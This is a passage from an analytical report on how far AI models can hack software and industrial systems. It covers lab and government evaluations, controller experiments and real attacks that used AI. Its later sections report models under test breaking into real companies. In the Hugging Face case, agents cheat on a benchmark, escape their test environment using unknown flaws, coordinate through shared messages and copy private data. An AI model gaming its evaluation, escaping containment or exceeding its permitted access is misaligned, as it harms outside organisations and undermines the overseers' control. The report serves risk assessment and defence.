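OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system because their makers may not have patched the flaws. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the trials.

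### Irregular's outside tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the company ran in cooperation with OpenAI. The largest was FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges on real phones, databases, browsers and other products. Each challenge has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model succeeds only if it obtains a hidden code that proves it reached the goal. The testers don't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. Some challenges use old versions of products with known flaws, so a success does not always involve a zero-day.

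Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty before the tests. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings are only approximate. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top band, Elite.

The flaws Astra found differed greatly in seriousness. One let an attacker with network access to a widely used database run commands on its server. Another let an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone also change or delete them. A third gave an attacker control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the attacker would need another exploit against an ordinary installation.

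Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, whereas in OpenAI's trials Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Several differences could explain this. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, web access and a team of assistants for up to 41 hours, while Irregular's test environments had no connection to the public internet. The goals also differed. Some FrontierCyber challenges set goals like taking control of a phone through a single incoming message, which is harder than gaining administrator rights on a machine the attacker can already use. Neither company defines "hardened" precisely enough to show that both meant the same thing.

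The small number of Elite challenges also limits what Irregular's result can show. If Astra had a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge, and the challenges were independent, it would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. The probability of seven failures would be 5% or less only if its chance on each were about 35% or higher. Irregular's result is therefore good evidence that Astra does not break such targets routinely, but not that it never could. OpenAI's two successes do not establish how often it would.

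### Attacks on whole networks

Breaking one program rarely gives an attacker everything they want. To test the steps that follow, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step path from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

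AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The version that doubled the success rate was an update to a model AISI had already tested, so a single evaluation can become outdated without any new product appearing. (AISI's second range includes industrial equipment and belongs with the tests on machinery.)

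The network had no defenders watching it and no defensive software, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access. Many real organisations have networks like that, but a well-run power company probably doesn't.

Another range, which anyone can use, was harder for GPT-5.5. The model solved 16.1% of the tasks that required breaking in through a web application and 31.7% of those that came after a break-in. With more specific hints, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. At least with GPT-5.5, then, a person who knows where to look could still improve the model's chances considerably.

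Irregular tested Astra on ten of its own long attack scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra also did better than Sol in Irregular's other tests, but it was barely better on tasks that tested evasion alone, succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%. If an attack required three such evasions, each with an independent 52% chance of success, only about one attempt in seven would stay hidden. A defender who monitors a network and responds quickly would still catch many such attacks.

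AISI also tracks how quickly models improve, measuring the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI estimates that the six longest tasks would each take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so this set of tasks can no longer measure its limit.

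AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap held, a downloadable model as capable as Astra would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A joint British and American assessment in July found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, still trailed the leading American models.

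### Was "Critical" the right reading?

OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The supervised trials meet most of this condition. Astra found unknown flaws, built exploits for them and did the research itself, though a person had to tell it to move on to the official version of the browser. It is doubtful that the trials covered "many" systems, because OpenAI described success against two hardened targets. Irregular's tests also had successes against databases and phones, but Irregular says none of those targets was fully hardened.

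The case for the Critical label is still good. Browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined software in the world, and a model that can break both within two days can probably break many products that have had less attention. OpenAI also treats its results as a lower bound, since longer runs or better tools might reveal more abilities. Wrongly labeling a model High could put dangerous abilities on sale with safeguards that are too weak, which is worse than causing some delay and refusing some requests from honest users by wrongly labeling it Critical. Critical was the sensible decision given what OpenAI knew in September, although the published evidence is stronger for the claim that the model can break some hardened systems than for the claim that it can break many.

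There is less evidence that Astra meets the second condition, carrying out a novel end-to-end attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Its record on Irregular's long scenarios suggests it can manage a long operation, and the browser trial suggests it can break into a strong target. No published test shows it doing both in one attack against active defenders.

OpenAI measured these abilities with production safeguards switched off, so the results show what a thief with a copy of the model, or a user who got past every safeguard, could do. At its release, the standard version of Astra was meant to refuse even to write a demonstration exploit.

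### Weaknesses in cryptography

Many products rely on the same few cryptography libraries, shared code that encrypts data and checks identities. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in some of the most popular ones. An attacker could use such flaws, for example, to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity or to read encrypted communications. These flaws were in the code rather than the underlying mathematics, so a patch can correct each one. If the mathematics is weak, a program can be insecure even without coding errors. A broken cryptographic standard would come closer to affecting "all software" than any single bug, because every product that uses the standard would have the weakness, and replacing the standard everywhere takes much longer than installing one patch.

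### From "many" to "all"

Astra left 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges unsolved and failed in most of its attempts on the newest V8 flaws, so it is far from having exploits for all software. The tests mostly cover products that researchers can easily obtain, such as browsers, phones, databases and open-source programs, rather than weapons or turbine controllers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, so the September results are better treated as a minimum for what current models can do.

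The remaining gap matters more to an attacker who needs to break into particular systems than to one who can choose among many. Suppose a model has a 38% chance of breaking into each system it tries, independently of the others. That figure is Astra's success rate on the FrontierCyber challenges, and real targets are not a random sample of those challenges, so this is only an illustration. An extortionist who would accept any of ten victims has a 99% chance of getting into at least one. A saboteur who must break into three specific systems in sequence to reach a particular machine has about a 5% chance of success. Most of the catastrophes that OpenAI's warning brings to mind seem closer to the saboteur's case, although a saboteur who fails unnoticed can try again when a better model comes out.

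## Tests of AI models against industrial equipment

Most tests of AI hacking use software that researchers can copy freely and restore after every failed attempt. They can't do that with a turbine, and they have published only a handful of tests of AI models against industrial systems. There is therefore much less evidence that a model could get from an office computer to industrial machinery than there is about attacks on browsers and operating systems.

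### Why skill with office software may not carry over

A model learns about popular software from huge amounts of public code, documentation and discussion. Much less is public about industrial controllers, so a model has few examples to learn from. Their makers usually keep the firmware private, and the controllers often exchange messages in formats that office computers never use. People also rarely discuss how to exploit such devices, according to Forescout, a security company that tried to exploit them with Anthropic's model Claude.

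This shortage may not last. Astra can already work out what most firmware does without the source code. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports the security company Kaspersky's warning that industrial firms are asking public AI models about their OT problems, and that the knowledge accumulating there will eventually help attackers. This would require the models' makers to train on those conversations, which business contracts often forbid, or someone to steal the conversations.

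Physical processes are also slow and hard to monitor from a distance. A program usually responds to an attack within seconds, so a model can see what went wrong and try again. A tank might take an hour to overflow, which leaves time for an alarm to alert an operator or a relief valve to open. If nothing seems to happen, the attacker can't easily tell whether the attack has failed or only needs more time.

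Stopping a process is usually much easier than damaging the equipment. Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected messages, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. To break the equipment, an attacker has to know which limits matter and keep the plant's protections from working. A model could therefore be able to cause stoppages long before it could cause an explosion.

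### Five stages of an industrial attack

"Hacked a power plant" could describe anything from reading a manager's email to wrecking a generator. A scale of five stages makes the experiments easier to compare:

1. Entry to the office network.
2. Entry to the control network, which connects the controllers and the operators' screens.
3. Command of a controller.
4. A physical effect, such as a stopped pump or a broken one.
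5. Defeat of the safety system.

The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline got no further than stage 1, though the company then shut the pipeline down. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 reached stage 4. Attackers don't have to go through the stages in order. If a utility has left a controller open to the internet, they can start at stage 3. Someone who wants an explosion may have to disable the safety system before causing any physical effect.

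### Simulated plants

AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The testers give the model access at the start, as they do in the institute's simulated company network, so it does not have to complete stage 1.

Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the seven-step attack in Cooling Tower in April 2026. The Decoder reports that it got stuck in the office-computing part of the range and never reached the industrial part, and that GPT-5.5 also failed in the office-computing part. AISI cautioned that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology, since it had not reached that part of the range.

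In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. This version must have got past the office computers and into the industrial part (stage 2), and it probably took command of simulated controls (stage 3). The result is weaker evidence of a physical effect, because AISI's announcement doesn't describe what happened to the simulated process. The announcement also doesn't mention a safety system. AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no later post devoted to the range, although several more capable models had come out by then.

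The update came within about a month of the failure. A model can look harmless to industry because it gets stuck in the ordinary part of a network, and that can change as soon as the model gets better at ordinary hacking.

An earlier experiment used a more realistic plant but gave the model much more help. In summer 2025, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They built a program around the model that turned plain-English instructions into sequences of attack steps, and they supplied some ready-made tools. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

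When one of the supplied tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude chose another known technique and carried on. The model was therefore working on at least one Windows computer, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it was an office machine or an operator's workstation, so it's unclear how far into the plant the model got.

The researchers wanted to test the plant's defences repeatedly, so a faster reconstruction is valuable to them even if a person chooses the attack. The three-hour figure doesn't include building the program or deciding what to attack. A lone attacker would have to do that work or find a model that could.

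### A real controller

On 1 September 2026, Forescout published an experiment with a real PLC. The researchers used a single WAGO controller in a test environment. News coverage linked the research to recent attacks in which hackers had targeted US water utilities through their controllers, but the experiment did not involve a water plant.

The researchers had already discovered a flaw in several products and written a working exploit for one WAGO controller. They asked Claude to adapt it to a second WAGO controller. Claude had the original exploit, a copy of the second controller's firmware, software for analysing the firmware, and a direct connection to the device. It therefore did not have to carry out stages 1 and 2 or find a new flaw.

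The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One session produced an exploit that didn't work. Another crashed the controller, but making it run code of their choosing took much longer. They switched to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when unsure, and steered it away from several dead ends. Daniel dos Santos, who heads the research group, told Cybersecurity Dive that the model "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

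The final stage of the work took eight and a half hours over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once Claude had solved the main problem, it took 12 minutes to produce two working versions that made the controller send harmless network messages. This counts as stage 3 in a limited sense, because Claude's code ran on the controller but didn't operate any machinery.

The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit so that they could keep controlling the device remotely. One of its attempts permanently disabled the device. In a real plant, that could have stopped whatever the device was running, and staff would have had to replace the device. The attacker would also have lost control of it, which would be a failure for an extortionist or a spy but might not be for someone who only wanted to cause a stoppage.

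Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without ruining the controller. Claude therefore gave an expert little or no advantage in this test. A beginner would have fared worse, with nobody to correct the model's mistakes. Claude also did not come close to stage 5, which the company's experts had reached in earlier research when they showed how the same flaw could help someone defeat the safety controls on a movable bridge. That work took substantial expertise and effort.

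But Opus 4.6 was already an old model by September, and Mythos Preview had proved far better than it at writing exploits for browser software. Its lead on industrial firmware could be smaller or larger, and nobody has published the same WAGO test with a newer model. While looking for the known flaw in the controller, Sonnet 4.6 may also have found a separate, previously unknown one. The researchers set it aside because they were testing something else.

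### Plans for attacks on power and water

The cybersecurity company Frenos studied planning, an earlier stage of an attack. It gave 10 AI models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach a particular objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

Sabin reported in October that three of the models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. These results don't reach any stage on the scale, because making a plan doesn't involve entering a network or moving a valve. They concern the knowledge an attacker needs before starting, which has been scarce. A model that reliably supplied it would be a real help to an attacker.

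How much a model would help an attacker depends on what Frenos counted as a successful plan, which the Axios article doesn't explain. A plan can be logical and still fail because a password has changed or a valve is stuck. Attackers also have to gather the kind of information about their target that Frenos supplied. Utilities publish some of it, but the details of a particular plant usually have to come from inside it.

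Three models that Frenos placed at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, although Sabin also describes the most adept models as "top-tier frontier models". The label therefore seems to cover two groups with very different results. Perhaps some of the lower-scoring models refused many of the requests. Frenos didn't disclose which models it tested, so outsiders can't check this.

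The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the strongest American one. The foreign model's score is well below 90%, but its users can remove its safeguards and ask as often as they like. They would still need to tell the good plans from the bad ones, which takes some of the expertise they hoped to get from the model.

### How far each test got

| Test | Target | Model | Human help | Furthest stage |
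|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, summer 2025 | Simulated water treatment plant | Claude Sonnet 4 | Purpose-built program and ready-made tools | Unclear; at least one Windows computer |
| AISI, April 2026 | Cooling Tower simulation | Mythos Preview, early version | Access to the network | 1, granted by the testers |
| AISI, May 2026 | Same simulation | Mythos Preview, newer version | Access to the network | At least 2 and probably 3, in simulation |
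| Forescout, September 2026 | One real WAGO controller | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.6 | Existing exploit, direct connection, expert guidance | 3, with no machinery involved |
| Frenos, October 2026 | Information about industrial targets | 10 unnamed models | Target information and a simple guiding program | None; plans only |

No published account describes a model damaging a running process or defeating a safety system. Killing thousands of people would take far more than the models did in these tests. Causing economic damage would take less, because a long stoppage can be expensive even if no machine is destroyed.

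Mythos Preview went through a whole simulated network without guidance, and Opus 4.6 ran code on a real controller with a lot of guidance, but no one has shown a single model doing both in one attack.

### Reasons the tests may overstate the danger

AISI's ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Other research suggests that defenders make a large difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes attacks by AI agents on several simulated networks, none of them reported as industrial. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. When the researchers added Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender in a military intelligence scenario, the attackers took over none of the 15 computers in 48 minutes. In a defended company network, the attackers needed three times as long to break in and compromised 45% fewer machines.

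Few small utilities have a defender that attentive. Plant operators watch the process, but they may not recognise an attack. When the Polish heat plant was attacked, its staff blamed a contractor but still began repairs within about half an hour. An operator can restart a pump without knowing why it stopped, but neither Cooling Tower nor Forescout's test included anyone who could do that.

The samples are small. If Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 independent attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. That would show that the model can complete this range, but not how reliably. The result also covers only one range, and another simulated plant with different equipment or a better-separated control network might have stopped the model every time.

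Forescout's test is smaller still, with one exploit and one device. Frenos ran far more tests, with 2,520 planning attempts. If it divided them equally among the models, each made 252, and chance would shift a 90% score by only about four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether Frenos's scenarios resemble real plants, and more attempts at the same scenarios wouldn't resolve that.

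Forescout and Frenos also sell security products, so they gain customers if industrial operators are worried. Forescout's report recommends the company's own framework for automated defence, but its main findings do not make AI look like a highly capable hacker, because the model needed an expert, ran up a large bill and destroyed the device. Frenos's result is harder to trust because the company did not name the models or fully explain the scoring. Anthropic also has an interest, because its article about the water plant promotes its model as a tool for defenders. AISI is a government body with no security product to sell, and its result is probably the most informative of the five, even though the range was undefended.

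### Reasons they may understate it

A determined attacker can keep going past the point where a test stops. AISI limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens and expected that recent models would do better with more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that about 8% of its shorter hacking tasks were solved only after a model had used at least 10 million tokens. No model finished the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and an attack on a plant is likely to be long.

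AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours, and that this rose to about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. An evaluator who used the smaller budget would have concluded that the models were far from able to carry out an attack requiring a full day of expert work.

Many individuals could afford larger budgets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Neither model is as capable as Mythos Preview. But if a model had a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

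Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas similarly said that once attackers are inside an industrial network, a model could quietly map it and look for weaknesses for as long as necessary, because "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". He also thought the models would have scored higher in his company's study with a better program around them.

Forescout's test may understate the danger for a different reason. It measured the ability to write an exploit for a controller, which many attackers don't need. The Iran-linked group that attacked American utilities used the manufacturers' own software to connect to exposed controllers. A model that is poor at exploiting firmware could still help someone use that software, or explain what a controller's program does. Forescout says attackers have easier ways to cause many kinds of disruption.

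Extra computing and repeated attempts are less useful once an attack reaches the machinery. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its work and recover from its mistakes, and suggested that it may help less when feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. Learning by trial and error is hard in a live plant because feedback is slow and a mistake may shut down the process or alert the operators. The 97% in the example above is based on ten fresh starts, but an attacker may get only one against a real target.

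An attacker can get those fresh starts elsewhere for part of the work, by buying a common controller and practising taking it over in private. If the device breaks, the attacker loses only its price. Practising the physical sabotage requires a simulation of the particular plant, and building an accurate one requires the plant's drawings, settings and operating limits. A model that could turn stolen documents into such a simulation would make long attempts useful at stages 4 and 5 as well. None of the five experiments tested for that ability.

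## Attacks in the field that used AI

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory published on 19 August by five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts to target the Siemens S7, a widely used family of industrial controllers. No other malicious use of AI on public record matches OpenAI's warning about industrial systems as closely.

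The hackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet that had old software or weak protection, such as a default password. AI helped them turn public information about the S7 into scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and alter a controller's memory and program. The agencies mention only known flaws and poor settings, so the hackers did not need a model that can find zero-days.

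The agencies nevertheless wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. They didn't name the model, explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or estimate how much time it had saved. Forescout's experts had struggled to get Claude to take over a controller by exploiting its firmware, but the S7 hackers had an easier task because many of their targets had little protection.

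The hackers mostly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The agencies said that defence manufacturers use the same controllers and could also become targets. The targeted models include a line of safety controllers, the kind of equipment that Triton's makers attacked in Saudi Arabia, but the agencies do not report that anyone has defeated one.

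The advisory reports no physical effects. Its assessment is that the hackers were testing tools and studying plants so that they could cause disruption later. It is unclear about how far the hackers had gone, because one passage lists changes to controllers' data among the activities observed and another describes them as a future step.

The agencies also did not say who the hackers were or how many took part. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, head of Frenos, who called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and thought the second half would take little effort. That may be true of stopping a pump, but Triton's failure makes it doubtful for anything worse.

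### The August attacks on utilities

Two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers targeting their controllers. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that the hackers affected water pressure in some towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. She also cites a *Telegraph* report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant around the same time, and that the plant shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider supply. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks had "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. He noted that the type of power plant was still unknown.

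These attacks and the advisory don't yet show that AI is shutting down utilities. The advisory describes AI-written scripts but no physical effects. The attacks on utilities did have effects, but nobody has published how much AI contributed to those attacks. Earlier in the year, Iran-linked hackers had reached American controllers using only the manufacturers' own software.

Experts told Sabin that AI was saving hackers time and study, but not fundamentally changing how they get into these systems. Mueller said that attackers might once have needed to get hold of a controller, or pore over its manuals, before they could target it. The saving matters for someone working alone, with no colleague who already knows the equipment.

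### One person doing a team's work

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic discovered the operation by monitoring its own service.

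Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end". According to OODA Loop, he said that one person could now do what would once have taken "a team of sophisticated actors". His account is good evidence that a model can replace the other members of a team, but weaker evidence that it can replace skill, because he was describing what a sophisticated person could do with Claude.

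The same Anthropic report describes another criminal who seemed unable to write working ransomware without Claude, but was selling it to others for $400 to $1,200. This case shows more clearly that AI can enable a beginner to make and sell ransomware, though criminals could already buy it before such models existed.

In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team described a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills and that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more capable team. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to abandon well-defended networks for easier ones, an approach better suited to extortion than to sabotaging a particular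 plant.

### How much the model really did

Anthropic's second major disclosure, in November 2025, described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

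Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret it had stolen. The spies therefore had to check its results, which takes time and some expertise. A beginner might not have known which results to doubt.

The estimate of the model's share of the work shows how much labour the spies saved, but not whether someone without their training could have run the campaign. If a model makes thousands of routine attempts and a person makes five decisions, the model has taken nearly all the actions, but the operation may still have depended on those five decisions.

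Outsiders had little evidence against which to check Anthropic's account. Many security professionals complained that the company had published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. The consultancy Thoughtworks considered both the threat and this scepticism, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*. The doubts were reasonable because Anthropic sells the model whose abilities it was describing, although a company could also hurt itself by announcing that spies have used its product.

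### A zero-day built with AI

Known flaws and weak passwords were enough for most of these attackers. The exception was a zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May 2026. It was the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that Google believed AI had helped develop. It bypassed the second login check (such as a code sent to a phone) in a popular tool for managing computers, but the attacker would still have needed a valid password.

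Google inferred AI's role from the style of the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google had "high confidence" in this conclusion and did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. This method would also miss AI-assisted exploits whose authors had cleaned up the code.

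The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and thinks it may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors probably also hindered the attack. Several well-known criminal groups were working together on the plan, so this was not one person acting alone, but it shows malicious people getting a model to help with the task at the centre of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

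### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. No criminal was involved, but the incidents are relevant because the models got in without skilled human guidance.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, after the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error at its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

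- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
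- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after failing to abandon its task. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

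In the first three cases, the models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. This may be the most useful fact for judging what a criminal could do, because it suggests that a model can break into some ordinary companies without human guidance and without the company noticing.

Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that assessment, concluding that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers reran the research model from points in its record, it usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. A tendency to keep attacking would help someone trying to misuse a model. But the models ran without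 the filters that protect Anthropic's public products, and the company found that the filters on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the original incidents.

A Meta model also exploited a flaw in an outside company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three organisations' systems in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding them in a public repository in the other two. Google said Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company. Irregular attributed the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google to the same problem in its test environment. The incidents are therefore closer to one accident with several models than to separate accidents at three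 companies, and we can't infer from them how often such break-ins would occur elsewhere.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This case was different because the testers had deliberately given the model access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

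### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July went much further. They found and combined previously unknown flaws, first to get out of OpenAI's test environment and then to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

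The models were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents (separate running copies of the models) discussed with one another. The agents left messages on an internal server, shared passwords and divided up the work. Some looked for answers on outside services. They eventually ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. Most already had the answer they needed but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it.

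Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, after which staff removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible when it published the disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an internal alert, and connected its findings to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance.

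Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts this intrusion with earlier attacks, in which people used AI for single tasks such as writing code or phishing emails. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Klein had also called the 2025 extortion "end-to-end". The Hugging Face intrusion differs from that case, in which a criminal chose to extort the 17 organisations, because no person chose Hugging Face as a target.

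A lone attacker could not simply repeat this. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, used what the company called "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", and pooled the results of many separate test runs. OpenAI has not said what that would cost a paying customer. Although the agents reached several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend, Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, considered the incident more about containment than about attackers, and argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome (McKerchar, 2026). That argument fits the Claude incidents well but the Hugging Face incident less so, because good passwords and prompt patching don't stop a zero-day, though isolating systems and watching them closely can limit the damage.

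### The cases compared

None of these cases supports the fourth link in the claim, an effect large enough to count as a catastrophe. Only the Siemens case involves both AI and machinery.

| Case | Who acted | People directing it | What it supports | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Unnamed hackers | Unknown | Malicious people can get AI help; attackers can reach controllers | US agencies; method unpublished |
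| Extortion, 2025 | A criminal | Apparently one | A model can do much of a team's work | Monitoring by the model's maker |
| Espionage, 2025 | Group linked to the Chinese state | Unknown | Malicious people can get a model to attack | Monitoring by the model's maker |
| Firewalls, 2026 | Russian-speaking criminal | One or a few | AI can give limited skills a wide reach | Amazon found the attacker's tools online |
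| Criminal zero-day, 2026 | Criminal groups | Several | AI can help criminals find and exploit a new flaw | Google found the exploit |
| Four Claude incidents, 2026 | Models under test | None | Models can break into weakly defended organisations unguided | Review of old test records |
| Meta and Google, 2026 | Models under test | None | The same | Irregular alerted the companies |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI models under test | None | Models can combine new flaws against a real company | The victim's own monitoring |

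### Attacks that leave no record

Anthropic said in 2025 that it could see only how Claude was used, and no AI company has a log of what a criminal does with an open-weight model. The victim sees the intruder's actions but usually can't tell whether an AI model generated them, or which one. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but could not work out whether the attacker was using a hosted model or a downloaded one.

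Even a company with complete logs may miss a break-in. Anthropic had the full records of its own tests, but its first search for such incidents missed the fourth because the company had overlooked a set of records. It found that break-in about seven months after it happened. Criminals are harder to find because they try to look like ordinary customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were buying anonymous access to premium models and using automated sign-ups to keep replacing their accounts.

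Attackers who use AI are probably also more competent than the known cases suggest, because careless people are easier to catch. A skilled attacker who uses a model privately for a few difficult steps may never appear in a report about AI. Investigators may also make the opposite error and credit a model with a person's work because they found an explanatory note in the malicious code. These errors can't be assumed to cancel out, so the known cases can't be used to estimate the true number of attacks.

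### Why attackers have done less than models can

By September 2026, in OpenAI's trials, Astra could break out of a current browser and take over a hardened operating system. None of the malicious attackers described here is known to have used AI for anything comparable. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

Much of the field evidence available in December 2026 describes what people could do with models from the spring or earlier. The extortion and espionage campaigns date from 2025, before Mythos Preview or Astra existed. Astra has been available only since September, and investigators need weeks or months to discover an attack and publish what they found.

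Safeguards may also be working. The models that broke into companies by accident were running with some or all of their usual protections off, while a criminal using a public product would have had to get past those protections. But the extortionist and the spies got help from a public product in 2025, so the protections of that time were far from complete. Newer ones may be better, but this is hard to tell from the outside because refused requests rarely become news.

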